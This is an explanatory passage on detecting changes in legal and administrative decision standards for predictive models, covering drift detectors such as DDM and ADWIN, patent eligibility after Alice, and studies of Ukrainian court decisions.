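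Congress and the courts later replaced part of the test for good faith. In 1984 Congress added a provision under which a court can approve a plan that commits all of the debtor's disposable income for three years. In *Zellner* (1987), the Eighth Circuit held that this ability-to-pay test had absorbed most of the *Estus* factors. The good-faith inquiry now focused on whether debtors had stated their debts and expenses accurately, misled the court, or manipulated the Bankruptcy Code. But in *In Re Gregory A. Lemaire* (1990), the full Eighth Circuit held that the factors Congress had not addressed still counted, including the type of debt and the debtor's sincerity. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota has since cited *Estus* as modified by *Zellner*. A model of good faith would therefore have to treat old cases as outdated on some questions and valid on others.

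The *LeMaire* case also shows that a new standard may use exactly the same features as the old one but weigh them differently. Gregory LeMaire had shot a man five times, served a prison sentence, and owed the victim about $50,000 in damages. His plan would have paid creditors about 42% of what they were owed. The bankruptcy judge considered all eleven *Estus* factors and approved it. The district court and a panel of the appeals court agreed. The full bench used the same factors but reversed, partly because the judge had given too little weight to the fact that Chapter 7 would not have cancelled this debt.

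A file that stores only the first decision in each case would record the Estus and LeMaire plans as approved. The clerk should add each reversal with its date. Otherwise, a detector would receive outcomes that a higher court has rejected.

### The Drift Detection Method

Most drift detectors monitor a model's errors and not its structure. A well-known one is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in 2004 in *Learning with Drift Detection*. The model predicts each case, the institution decides it, and the detector records whether the prediction was right. After i cases with an error rate of p, the standard deviation of that rate is

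s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores p and s from the point where their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and an alarm when the current sum reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s.

Suppose the lowest point comes after 400 cases, with an error rate of 10%. Then s = √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 0.015, so the warning line is 0.13 and the alarm line is 0.145. The institution then changes its standard, and the model is wrong about 25% of new cases. After 45 new cases, it has made about 51 errors in 445 cases, an error rate of 11.5%. Since s is still about 0.015, the sum of the error rate and s reaches the warning line. After 100 new cases, it has made about 65 errors in 500 cases, or 13%, and the sum reaches the alarm line. In practice, chance would make both points come somewhat earlier or later.

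At the alarm, DDM discards the old model and trains a new one on the cases decided since the warning, about 55 here. If the error rate falls back after a warning without reaching the alarm line, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

Rissland and Friedman's program checked whether the replacement predicted better before accepting it, but DDM does not. Accepting the replacement without this check worked well in many of Gama and colleagues' tests, several of which reversed the correct answers at each change. On one of these, a neural network's final error rate was 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. A perceptron, a simpler model, gained little or nothing on most of the artificial data sets. On Australian electricity prices, where nobody knew whether or when a change had happened, a decision tree's error rate on the last day was 18.7% when trained on all the data, 12.5% when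 trained on the last year, and 10.4% with DDM. DDM detected no drift in census data from a single point in time, where there should have been none.

If courts have only refined a standard, training on 55 recent decisions and discarding 400 older ones could do more harm than good. The alarm could still be useful if it prompted a person to read the recent decisions before anyone replaced the model.

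### Changes that an error count can miss

DDM averages errors over the whole period since its last reset, so a long stable history slows it down. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 25% after 4,000 cases instead of 400, DDM takes about 270 decisions to raise the alarm instead of 100. Rissland and Friedman's data had about five cases a year, so even 100 decisions would take two decades. Courts publish too few good-faith rulings for this kind of detector, which is a reason to look at the structure of the tree or read the opinions instead.

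Gradual changes take even longer to detect. Suppose the error rate is 10% over the first 400 cases and then rises by one percentage point every 100 cases. DDM raises an alarm about 940 cases after the rise begins, when the model is wrong about 19% of new cases.

A change that affects only a rare type of case may never cause an alarm. If that type makes up 5% of cases and the model's error rate on it jumps from 10% to 60%, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 12.5%. With the lines from the first example, the expected value of p + s never reaches the warning line. The clerk could run a separate detector for each type of case, but each would receive fewer decisions, and more detectors would produce more false alarms.

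The number of errors can even fall when the standard changes, as it did when the electricians' board became stricter towards applicants with short experience. DDM would then raise no alarm. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that detectors should respond only to rising error, since only worse performance calls for action. That rule is reasonable for someone who cares only about the number of correct predictions, but it is a poor way to detect a changed standard, because the board's model still gave those applicants a 40% chance of approval when the true figure was 10%.

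The clerk can avoid this problem by tracking the difference between the predicted probability and the decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. In the first year this difference averages zero. Under the stricter standard, it averages 30 percentage points for applicants with short experience and 15 percentage points overall.

### Comparing two windows

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is another common detector. It can monitor errors or any other series of numbers within fixed limits, such as the clerk's differences. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance would likely explain, ADWIN drops older results until the difference is no longer significant. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

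In the DDM example, ADWIN can compare the 400 decisions before the jump, which have 10% errors, with the 100 after it, which have 25%. Unlike in DDM, a long history does not hide the jump, because ADWIN can compare the newest decisions with all earlier ones. ADWIN's usual test also reacts to a fall in the average.

The difference has to be large when either part is small. If the true error rate is still 10%, five or more errors in 20 decisions occur by chance about 4% of the time. A detector repeats its test many times, so if it raised an alarm whenever this happened, false alarms would soon make it useless. ADWIN therefore sets a stricter limit, so it needs more decisions before it can react.

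Iovine and colleagues show how much the results of both methods depend on the model whose errors they monitor. They ran detectors with several models on an artificial data stream with gradual changes. The table gives the results for naive Bayes (a simple probability model) and a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as cases arrive).

| Model | Detector | Changes missed | Average delay, in cases | Average gap between false alarms, in cases |
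|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 70% | 2,689 | 238,456 |
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 40% | 518 | 9,728 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 40% | 711 | 1,408 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 20% | 603 | 6,846 |

DDM almost never raised a false alarm with naive Bayes, but it missed most of the changes. With the Hoeffding tree, it missed fewer changes but raised false alarms about 170 times as often. An institution therefore learns little from reading that a detector is "reliable" unless it also knows which model the developers used. In the full benchmark of ten detectors and 16 data sets, the detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

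Gradual change is hard to detect partly because there is no correct place to split the window. Suppose the electricians' board lowers its approval rate for short experience evenly from 40% in January to 10% in December, with a steady flow of applications. Wherever the clerk splits the year, the average rate before the split is only 15 points higher than the average after it, half the actual fall of 30 points. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue more generally in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift a detector finds depends on the chosen windows and may not match what happened in the underlying process.

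They also point out that people can rarely check an alarm, because nobody knows when real data streams changed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) deals with this by adding simulated changes to real data. Gower-Winter and colleagues reject other researchers' practice of treating better predictions after an alarm as evidence that the alarm was right. A detector that raises many alarms makes the model retrain often, and frequent retraining can help even if no alarm matched a real change. On a stream of electricity data, naive Bayes was right 76.3% of the time on its own and 82.4% with the detector DDM, while repeating the last outcome was right 84.8% of the time.

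The good-faith cases illustrate the opposite error, in which the standard really changed but the replacement tree predicted no better. Predictions alone were a poor guide to whether a standard had changed or stayed the same. For courts, a better check is to have a lawyer read the judges' published reasons to see whether a ruling announced a new test.

### Detecting a change before the decisions arrive

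DDM and ADWIN need decisions to monitor errors, and these can arrive late. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), it takes 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent and 12 to 36 months to learn how a consumer loan turned out. An institution's own decision is usually available as soon as it closes the case, but if the institution lets the model decide, new human decisions stop arriving. If officials still review the model's recommendations, the override rate can serve as an alarm.

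Some detectors use only the new cases, without their decisions. They compare the features of recent cases with those of older ones, or monitor the model's predictions and confidence. These methods can detect a change in the case mix, but they cannot in general detect a changed standard, for the same reason that label-shift estimates could not detect the stricter board.

If the standard changes but nothing else does, a detector of this kind that used to raise an alarm in 5% of months will still do so in 5% of months. Making it more sensitive would increase false alarms as much as correct ones.

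Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this for systems that estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong, since those estimates are also calculated from the features. Sanderink tested them on groups of 10,000 images, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combined estimates scored 0.955 at detecting a change when the images were corrupted, but exactly 0.500 when only the correct labels changed.

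Solozobov found the same limit with 1.37 million loans. Changing the recorded outcomes but not the applications left the readings of all four monitors exactly the same. This result was certain because the monitors do not use the outcomes, so the experiment confirms the logic but does not measure how often such changes occur. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) tested seven detectors of this type on eleven real data streams. They likewise say that these detectors can detect a change in P(y|x) only if the features also change.

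When an institution changes its rules, the features of its cases may well change too, because people respond to the new rules. After *Estus*, lawyers had a reason to propose longer plans and to offer unsecured creditors something. If they did, the plans filed would change, and a detector without access to the courts' decisions could raise an alarm. But it would do so only after lawyers had learned of the ruling, and it would raise the same alarm if debtors' incomes had risen.

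A practical compromise is to have people decide some of the cases. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes methods that select the most informative cases for people to label, and warns that these methods can stop working when the data or the type of model changes. A random sample avoids that problem. Suppose the electricians' board lets a model handle most applications but has its members decide 30 randomly chosen ones from applicants with short experience. They would approve about 12 under the old standard and about 3 under the stricter one. If the old standard still applied, the chance of three or fewer approvals would be about 3 in 10,000.

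Sanderink also found that outcomes revealed failures better than uncertainty estimates did in a model that ranks shares. The model's rankings sometimes stop working without any unusual movement in the market. Combined uncertainty estimates scored about 0.55 at identifying bad days, while a monitor that used early, partial results of the rankings scored 0.796. That monitor also raised its alarm a median of 25 trading days sooner than one that used a slower average of final results. A licensing board's requests for further documents might serve as similar early results if they usually come before a refusal. The clerk would have to check that link again after a change, since a board can also change what it asks for.

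## Patent eligibility after the Alice ruling: a change with a known date

The standard for American software patents changed on June 19, 2014, when the US Supreme Court decided *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*. A clerk who knows the date of such a change does not need a drift detector to find it.

Section 101 of the US Patent Act lists the kinds of invention that can receive a patent. Courts have long excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Alice Corporation owned patents on a way to reduce the risk that one side of a financial trade pays and the other doesn't. A computer acted as a go-between, kept a running account for each side and allowed only trades that both could afford. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that using a go-between is an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer does not make it eligible for a patent. It applied a two-step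 test from its 2012 decision in *Mayo v. Prometheus*. An examiner first asks whether the application claims an abstract idea or another excluded subject. If so, the examiner asks whether it adds enough to turn the idea into an invention.

Suppose two companies apply for patents on nearly identical software that splits a restaurant bill between the diners' phones. One examiner reads the first application in May 2014, before the Alice ruling, and could accept it because it requires a machine. Another reads the second in September, after the ruling, and has to ask what the software adds to the old idea of splitting a bill, beyond the ordinary functions of a phone.

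### The patent office's study

In *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), Toole and Pairolero, two economists at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), measured how much examiners' decisions changed. They checked whether each application's *first office action*, the examiner's first written decision, included a rejection for ineligible subject matter. Later decisions also depend on how the applicant's lawyers respond.

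The study compared two groups of patent classes. The 33 "Alice-affected" classes, such as cryptography and business data processing, had come up in court cases about abstract ideas. The other 382, such as brushes, locks and glass manufacturing, had not come up in any eligibility case. The study used only applications filed before the ruling, so no applicant could have drafted one with *Alice* in mind.

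| First actions with a Section 101 rejection | Before *Alice* | After *Alice* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice-affected technologies | 21.1% | 28.3% | +7.2 points |
| Other technologies | 5.4% | 6.2% | +0.8 points |

Some of the 7.2-point rise may have causes other than the ruling, so a before-and-after count could overstate the ruling's effect. Examiners also use Section 101 to reject inventions that cannot work and second patents on the same invention, and a rise in those rejections could affect every technology. The *difference-in-differences* method treats the 0.8-point change in the other group as the change that would have happened without the ruling, which leaves 6.5 points.

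Toole and Pairolero then fitted a regression to about a million applications from 2013 to 2016, adjusting for the month, the technology, the examiner and the breadth of the patent claims. Adjusting for the examiner reduces the risk of mistaking staff turnover for a changed standard. The estimated effect averaged 4.7 percentage points and was larger for applications written in more abstract language, as one would expect from a ruling about abstract ideas.

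Toole and Pairolero's best-known finding is that the likelihood of an eligibility rejection in the affected technologies rose by 31% in the 18 months after the ruling. To get this relative figure, they took the rise from May 2014 to December 2015, subtracted the rise in the other technologies, and divided the result by the May 2014 rate. From a starting rate of 21%, a 31% increase would be about 6.5 percentage points.

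Examiners also disagreed more. For each technology and half-year, the study calculated the share of each examiner's first actions that included an eligibility rejection, and then the variance of those shares. Two examiners with shares of 10% and 40% have the same average as two with shares of 20% and 30%, but nine times the variance. By December 2015, the variance had risen by 26% relative to the other technologies.

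That second result is less certain. Examiners had fewer and fewer applications left from before the ruling, and shares based on a few cases vary more by chance. The study adjusted for the number of applications, but when Toole and Pairolero ended the data in 2015 instead of 2016, the estimated effect on variance was about a third smaller, though still statistically significant. If the increase is real, decisions made after *Alice* would be harder to predict even for a model trained only on them, unless its inputs identified the examiner.

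### What a comparison group can and cannot rule out

The electricians' clerk split the change in the approval rate into a case-mix part and a standard part, but this method accounts only for facts in the file. A comparison group can also remove the effect of unrecorded changes, provided they affect both groups equally. For example, if a new deadline raised every examiner's rejection rate by the same amount, subtracting the comparison group's change would remove that increase.

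Comparing the affected group with an unaffected one would not cancel out a change that affected only software. If software companies had started filing vaguer applications in 2014, rejections would have risen in the affected group alone. The restriction to earlier filings excludes applications drafted in response to the ruling, but it creates a smaller problem, because the applications still waiting in late 2015 may not have been typical.

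The method also assumes that without *Alice*, the two groups would have moved in parallel. Toole and Pairolero checked this month by month from January 2013. Before the ruling, the gap between the groups differed significantly from its May 2014 level in only two months, September and October 2013. They also describe a joint test of all the earlier months, but they state its null hypothesis the wrong way round. If it was the usual test, the result means the groups did not move exactly in parallel. With a million applications, even a trivial difference could produce that result, so the monthly estimates are more informative.

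"In parallel" can mean by the same number of points or by the same percentage. The rate in the other technologies rose by 0.8 points, or 14%. If the rate in the affected technologies would also have risen by 14% without the ruling, it would have reached 24.1%, and the effect of *Alice* in the raw figures is 4.3 points instead of 6.5. Both effects are substantial, but the data can't show which is right.

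The grouping probably makes the estimate too low. The 33 affected classes include elevators, drilling and drugs, where most applications were at little risk of rejection under *Alice*. If the ruling also made examiners in the other group stricter, the subtraction removed part of its effect from the estimate.

*Alice* did not change the rules on novelty, obviousness or clarity, and the study found no sudden jump in rejections on those grounds after the ruling. This is the most convincing check, because those rejections would probably have risen too if examiners had become stricter about software or if the applications had become worse.

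### Guidance that reversed much of the change

The patent office later moved the standard back. In April 2018 it issued a memorandum to examiners on applying the appeals court ruling in *Berkheimer*. Toole and Pairolero estimate that this lowered the rate of eligibility rejections by 1.6 percentage points but had no distinct effect on variation between examiners. In January 2019 the office issued much broader guidance, which limited the categories of abstract idea and told examiners to ask whether an application put the idea to practical use. A year later, the likelihood of an eligibility rejection in the affected technologies had fallen by 25% and variation between examiners by 44%. These estimates have fewer controls than those for *Alice*, because the data included unpublished applications whose text the researchers could not use.

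No court had changed the law in the meantime. *Sixteen Years of §101* (Crouch, 2026) attributes the guidance to the policy views of Andrei Iancu, then the office's director. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, does not defer to the guidance, so a court can still strike down a patent that an examiner granted under it. A model trained on examiners' decisions learns the office's standard, which may differ from the courts'.

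Crouch, who writes the patent law blog Patently-O, tracked eligibility rejections from 2010 to early 2026. In three groups of examiners who handle business methods, about 30–40% of rejection letters included an eligibility rejection before *Alice*, roughly 90% after it, and about 50% after the 2019 guidance. From 2021, the rate drifted back up to the high 50s, although the guidance had not changed. Crouch found that a shift towards riskier technologies did not explain the overall drift, and suspects the change of directors did.

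These figures are approximate. In *Revisiting Sixteen Years of §101 After a Data Correction* (2026), Crouch reported that the text-recognition software had silently failed on the longest letters and the office's bulk data left out many rejections. If more letters were missing in some years than in others, the difference could look like a change in the standard.

### Models that predict whether a patent will be granted

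*The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset of more than 4.5 million patent applications filed from 2004 to 2018. It contains each application as the inventor first submitted it, before any amendments. A model trained instead on the final text of granted patents could learn to recognise the amendments. An application counts as accepted if the office granted it, and as rejected if the applicant abandoned it after a rejection. The paper's tests exclude pending applications.

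They trained models to predict the outcome from an application's abstract or its claims, which define what the patent would cover. The test sets contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected applications, so guessing would score 50%. No model scored above 64% in any field. The best result, in data processing, came from naive Bayes, and larger language models did no better there. None of the models had information about earlier inventions, which examiners need to judge whether an invention is new.

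Suzgun and colleagues also trained a model on applications filed from 2011 to 2013 and tested it on earlier and later ones. In most fields its accuracy declined over time, faster in semiconductors and wireless communication and slower in medical diagnosis and surgery. They interpret this as a sign that standards for acceptance change more quickly in fast-moving fields.

The declines could have other causes. New technologies bring new words, as the coronavirus did for newspaper comments, and a model may misread them even if examiners apply the same standard. More applications from recent years are also still pending, so the decided ones over-represent cases that the office finished quickly. The decline was also among the fastest in semiconductor devices, which are in none of the 33 Alice-affected classes.

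The experiment did not isolate the effect of *Alice* either, which Suzgun and colleagues leave to future work. They split applications by filing date, so their training data probably included many decisions made after the ruling. In Toole and Pairolero's data, about 45% of first actions with a rejection in December 2015, 18 months after *Alice*, still concerned applications filed before it. A better test would compare a model's errors on applications filed in the same months but decided shortly before or shortly after June 19, 2014, both in software and in other fields.

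### Adjusting the records when the date is known

An engineer who wants to keep using old patent records can first label each one with the eligibility rule in force on the day the application was decided. Labeling by filing date would assign the wrong rule to many applications, and so would labeling by calendar year, because each rule applied for about half of 2014.

The list of rules needs checking against the decisions. According to Crouch, examiners hardly changed their behaviour after *Mayo*, although it introduced the test that *Alice* later applied. *After LKQ* (Crouch, 2026) describes a similar response to a ruling on design patents. Two years after that ruling, a study of 297 cases found that examiners had deleted the old standard wording from their letters but were rejecting applications at the same rate. After 2021, by contrast, the decisions drifted without a new rule.

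The next step is to find out which old outcomes a new rule puts in doubt. This depends on the ground of the decision and on the direction of the change:

| Old outcome | If the eligibility rule becomes stricter | If it becomes more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | In doubt | Still a grant |
| Refused on eligibility alone | Still a refusal | In doubt |
| Refused on another ground, with or without eligibility | Still a refusal | Still a refusal |

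Suppose a file contains 1,000 software applications: 600 grants, 50 refusals on eligibility alone and 350 refusals on other grounds. If the rule becomes more lenient, only the 50 eligibility refusals are in doubt, so an engineer can drop them or ask an expert to relabel them, and keep the other 950 records. If the rule becomes stricter, all 600 grants are in doubt, because each passed the old eligibility test. Dropping them would leave only refusals, and a model trained on those would predict refusal for every application.

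The engineer therefore has to narrow down which grants to review. Grants in which the applicant overcame an eligibility rejection are obvious candidates. A classifier could suggest others, and Suzgun and colleagues cite work by Acikalin and coauthors that classified patents by their exposure to *Alice*. The table also assumes that the new rule is either stricter for every application or more lenient for every one. A rule that is stricter about finance and more lenient about machine learning would need a separate table for each field.

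It is usually better to train a separate model for each ground for rejection. The eligibility model then needs decisions made under the new rule, while the models for novelty, obviousness and clarity can keep all 1,000 records. Patent records suit this approach because the office trains examiners to raise every ground in the first action, so an application that fails on eligibility still has a usable decision on novelty. Rejections on the other grounds did not jump after *Alice*, which supports keeping all the records for those models.

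Combining the models requires an estimate of how often the same applications get both an eligibility rejection and a rejection on another ground. Suppose 30% of applications get an eligibility rejection and 60% get a rejection on another ground. If the two were independent, 28% would get neither (0.7 × 0.4), but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on the overlap. The engineer can estimate the overlap from recent decisions.

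The Harvard dataset's label does not include the ground for a refusal. Toole and Pairolero obtained the grounds by matching application numbers and letter dates to another public dataset. That dataset covers letters from 2008 to mid-2017, so they needed the office's internal records for the 2019 guidance.

### Why a year cannot predict the next rule

A simpler option is to give the model the year as an extra input and let it learn how decisions differed from year to year. Suzgun and colleagues trained one model on applications from all fields, adding the title, issue year and field to the abstract. It was right 62% of the time overall, but only 57% on business data processing, a field central to *Alice*. They did not report results for the same model without the year, so it is unclear how much the year helped.

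Unlike a list of rules, a year input can capture unannounced drift in the standard. But the model must combine the year with the application's content. If the year only raises or lowers every application's chances by the same amount, the model's predictions won't reflect that *Alice* mattered most for abstractly worded software.

A model that takes the year as an input has no decisions from future years to learn from. Suppose an engineer trains a model on 2015 to 2018, when the rate of eligibility rejections rises from 26% to 32%, two points a year. If the model fits a straight line to the year, it will predict 34% for 2019. A decision tree will put 2019 in the same branch as 2018 and predict about 32%. If the model has a separate parameter for each year, training never adjusts the one for 2019, so the prediction depends on that parameter's default value. If new guidance then cuts the rate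 by a quarter, to 24%, the first two predictions will be too high, and the third will be right only if the default happens to be.

A better model would not solve this. Imagine two histories that are identical until the end of 2018. In one, the patent office issues lenient guidance in January 2019 and the rate falls to 24%. In the other, the Supreme Court issues a stricter ruling and the rate rises to 40%. The training records are the same in both, so the model makes the same prediction for 2019 and must be wrong in at least one. Once examiners have decided enough cases under the new rule, the year becomes useful for prediction again.

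### Eligibility decisions in 2025 and 2026

The patent office has since moved its standard further in applicants' favour. On August 4, 2025, Deputy Commissioner Kim wrote to three groups of examiners who handle software. Kim's *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101* (2025) told them to reject an application in a close case only if it was more likely than not to be ineligible. According to Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* (2025), examiners also had to distinguish applications that recite an abstract idea from those that merely involve one.

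John Squires became director in September 2025 and soon sat on the panel that decided *Ex parte Desjardins*. The application covered a way to train a machine-learning model on new tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. The office's appeal board had, on its own initiative, rejected the application as ineligible. Squires's panel agreed that the application contained a mathematical concept, but vacated the rejection because the method improved how the model itself worked. The office made the decision a binding precedent in November, and on December 5 *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the examiners' manual with immediate effect.

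Both memoranda state that they announce no new practice, so an engineer who took them literally would not add a new rule to the list. Yet the appeal board's decisions changed sharply. Borella and DeGroft (2026) counted 977 appeals against eligibility rejections in 2025. The board had upheld between 87% and 91% of such rejections each year from 2021 to 2024, and 88.3% in the first three quarters of 2025. In the last quarter it upheld 75.4% overall and 48.3% in the group of examiners that covers most general software.

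Chance is unlikely to explain a 13-point drop, because the totals imply about 260 appeals in that quarter. A different mix of appeals is also unlikely to explain all of it, because applicants had filed many of them before Squires arrived. In *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires* (2026), for example, Crouch discusses an appeal numbered in 2024 that the board decided in October 2025. But neither count has a comparison group, such as appeals about novelty in the same months, which could show whether the board had become more lenient in general.

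Examiners seem to have changed much less. *Sixteen Years of §101* found only a small decrease in their eligibility rejections under Squires, subject to the later data correction. *Recent tools added to the Section-101 toolbox* (2026), a post on Oppedahl's blog, reports that some examiners still routinely reject software applications as ineligible. Crouch argues that examiners respond more to training and detailed guidance, like that of 2019, than to board decisions and directors' speeches. That is plausible, but the data ended only a few months after *Desjardins* entered the manual.

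The office also encouraged applicants to submit sworn evidence of eligibility, in memoranda of December 2025 and April 2026. This could eventually change the mix of cases as well as the standard. That change had barely begun by February 2026, when Crouch (2026) searched several hundred declarations and found only seven about eligibility. A model that predicts first actions may therefore need little adjustment so far, but a model that predicts appeals needs a new rule starting in autumn 2025.

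The courts' standard has not changed with the patent office's. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to how the Federal Circuit judges eligibility (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). Congress could still replace the standard by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, a bill that would abolish all judge-made exceptions, including the one for abstract ideas (Crane, 2026, *PERA*). If it passed, many old refusals based on eligibility alone would be in doubt, but refusals for lack of novelty would remain usable.

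## Ukrainian court decisions, 2008–2026: what training on old records costs

The US patent office changed its eligibility rule on dates that an engineer can look up, but Ukrainian courts went through several overlapping changes. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, about 40 courts in occupied areas stopped working under Ukrainian jurisdiction. A judicial reform followed in 2017, and after the full-scale invasion of 2022, martial law altered deadlines and appeals. An engineer can't label each old Ukrainian decision with a single rule, but can measure how much training on old decisions worsens a model's performance.

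In May 2026, Ovcharov trained and tested four language models on 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial court decisions from three periods: 2008–2013 (pre-war), 2014–2021, and 2022–2026 (the full-scale invasion). The models read the start of each decision's section on the facts and predicted whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. Two were the general base and large versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, and two were versions with additional training on legal texts. Ovcharov trained each model on one period at a time and tested it on the last tenth of the decisions from every period. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, where 100 is perfect.

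### Stale training and harder cases

Models trained on pre-war decisions scored 11.2 to 27.2 points lower on decisions from 2022–2026 than on pre-war ones. Old training may not explain the whole drop, because if the newer cases are harder to predict, even a model with up-to-date training will score lower on them. Measuring the effect of old training requires comparing models trained on old decisions with models trained on new ones, using the same new cases.

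| Model | Old training, old cases | Old training, new cases | New training, new cases | Headline fall | Cost of old training on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| General, large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Legal, base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal, large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 |

For the general models, about a third of the headline fall remains even after training on new records. For the legal models, the headline fall is smaller than the loss from training on old records, because they already did poorly on pre-war cases. Ovcharov concludes that legal pretraining makes models less sensitive to time, though less accurate. But on the new cases, training on old records lowered the legal models' scores by about 16 points on average, the same as for the general models.

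Differences of two or three points mean little here, because the paper's two sets of scores for models tested on their own period differ from each other by up to three points.

Other evidence suggests that the newer cases are harder. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), Ovcharov gave 504 decisions to two much larger language models without training them on any Ukrainian decisions. Their accuracy was 22 and 29 points lower on decisions from 2022–2026 than on pre-war ones. Harder cases or less reliable outcome labels could explain these drops, but training on old decisions can't.

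The results differ on when the old records lost their value. The general base model scored 48.4 on the newest cases when trained on 2014–2021, hardly more than with pre-war training, so most of its loss seems to have come with the invasion. The large model scored 51.4 with the same training, more than halfway from 41.0 to 59.1, so more of its loss came earlier.

### Why new training also works on old cases

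The general base model trained on 2022–2026 decisions scored 69.3 on pre-war cases, 9 points more than on cases from its own period. Much of that difference probably arises because the old cases are easier. But the model also did slightly better on them than the one trained on pre-war decisions, which scored 67.2. Training on new decisions therefore didn't lower the score on old cases, although training on old decisions lowered the score on new cases by 13.4 points. Three of the four models show this pattern. The exception is the large legal model, which scored 3.6 points lower on pre-war cases when trained on new ones.

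Ovcharov's explanation is that lawmakers mostly add laws and seldom abolish them. Courts in 2024 still apply pre-war statutes alongside newer ones, so a model trained on their decisions learns from both, while a model trained on decisions from 2010 has no examples involving martial law.

If this is right, the change resembles the refinement of good faith in American bankruptcy law more than a replacement of the old standard. If courts had started deciding familiar claims the opposite way, a model trained on new decisions should do badly on old ones. It doesn't, which is some evidence that courts still treat those claims much as they used to. But the models make enough errors that a moderate change could fail to show up in their results.

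Some of Ovcharov's examples are new criminal offences, such as collaborating with the occupier, which don't fit the data because the decisions are civil and commercial. *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides separate evidence of change in civil law. It measured how well one can predict which articles of a legal code courts cite together. On a scale where 1 is perfect, predictability fell from 0.35 to 0.15 in civil law, around the time of the 2017 reform, and stayed near 0.40 in criminal procedure. The drop shows that civil courts changed which articles they cited together, but not that they reached different outcomes.

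The F1 score of the general base model trained on pre-war decisions fell most on dismissed claims, by 21.8 points, compared with 10.4 for partly granted ones. Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal under martial law. The sampling may also have contributed, because dismissals made up about 22% of the pre-war decisions but a third of the newer ones. A model trained on the pre-war decisions would therefore tend to predict too few dismissals.

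### What the Ukrainian scores leave open

For the two later periods, Ovcharov selected 50,000 decisions for each of the three outcomes. Even if courts had dismissed 20% of claims in one period and 40% in the next, a third of the sampled decisions would be dismissals in both. The study therefore cannot show whether courts became stricter, and the models' probabilities don't match the rates that real claimants face.

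A program assigns the outcome labels by searching each ruling for set phrases. In a check of 300 decisions for the companion paper, about 9% of such labels were wrong. A second language model disputed all ten labels of "partially granted", the outcome in a third of the later decisions in the main study. If the program makes more mistakes with recent wording, some of the apparent drift comes from labeling errors.

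A simple model that counts words and word pairs beat all four language models. When trained on cases from the same period as the test cases, it scored 86.5% on pre-war cases and 69.3% on the newest. These scores aren't directly comparable with the language models' because they are the share of correct predictions on a smaller sample with the natural mix of outcomes. Most claims in that mix succeed, so a model can score well by usually predicting success. Ovcharov also suggests that the word-count model benefited from using the full text, which includes phrases that reveal the outcome. When trained on pre-war cases, it scored 58.6% on the newest cases, 27.9 points below its pre-war score. The older training data accounts for 10.7 points of that fall, the difference between 69.3% and 58.6%.

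Above all, the study does not separate the effects of new kinds of cases from those of a changed standard. The mix of cases very likely changed. According to *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), the number of Ukrainian court decisions fell by 30.7% in 2022 and rose by 34.8% in 2023, and the claims that reached court during the invasion probably differed from earlier ones. To isolate the effect of the standard, a researcher would need to compare decisions on similar claims, such as unpaid loans of similar size, before and after each change.

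### Earlier tests on other courts

Before the Ukrainian study, researchers had tested models on later cases from other courts. *PILOT* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the Strasbourg court would find violated. BERT's F1 score was 0.796 with a random split and 0.677 on later cases. As with Ovcharov's headline falls, the scores come from different test cases. The model also fitted its training cases less well in the chronological test, so the age of the records may not explain the whole gap.

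*ChronosLex*, also from 2024, contains a better comparison. It trained one model on the older half of the training records and another on the newer half, with the same number of cases in each, and tested both on the same later cases. In predicting which articles the Strasbourg court found violated, the model trained on newer records scored 64.5 and the one trained on older records scored 62.9. For the articles that applicants said had been violated, the scores were 75.0 and 70.5. Using the older records lowered the scores by 1.6 and 4.5 points, far less than in Ukraine, where the courts went through much greater upheaval. Training on both halves together gave the best scores, 67.0 and 75.3. These results agree with Steging and colleagues' finding that going back 5 or 35 years made little difference for the right to a fair trial.

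Finding relevant precedents may be more sensitive to time. *ECtHR-PCR* (Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair, 2024) trained search models on European Court of Human Rights cases up to 2014. As the test cases moved from 2018 to 2022, its neural models became worse at finding the precedents the court cited.

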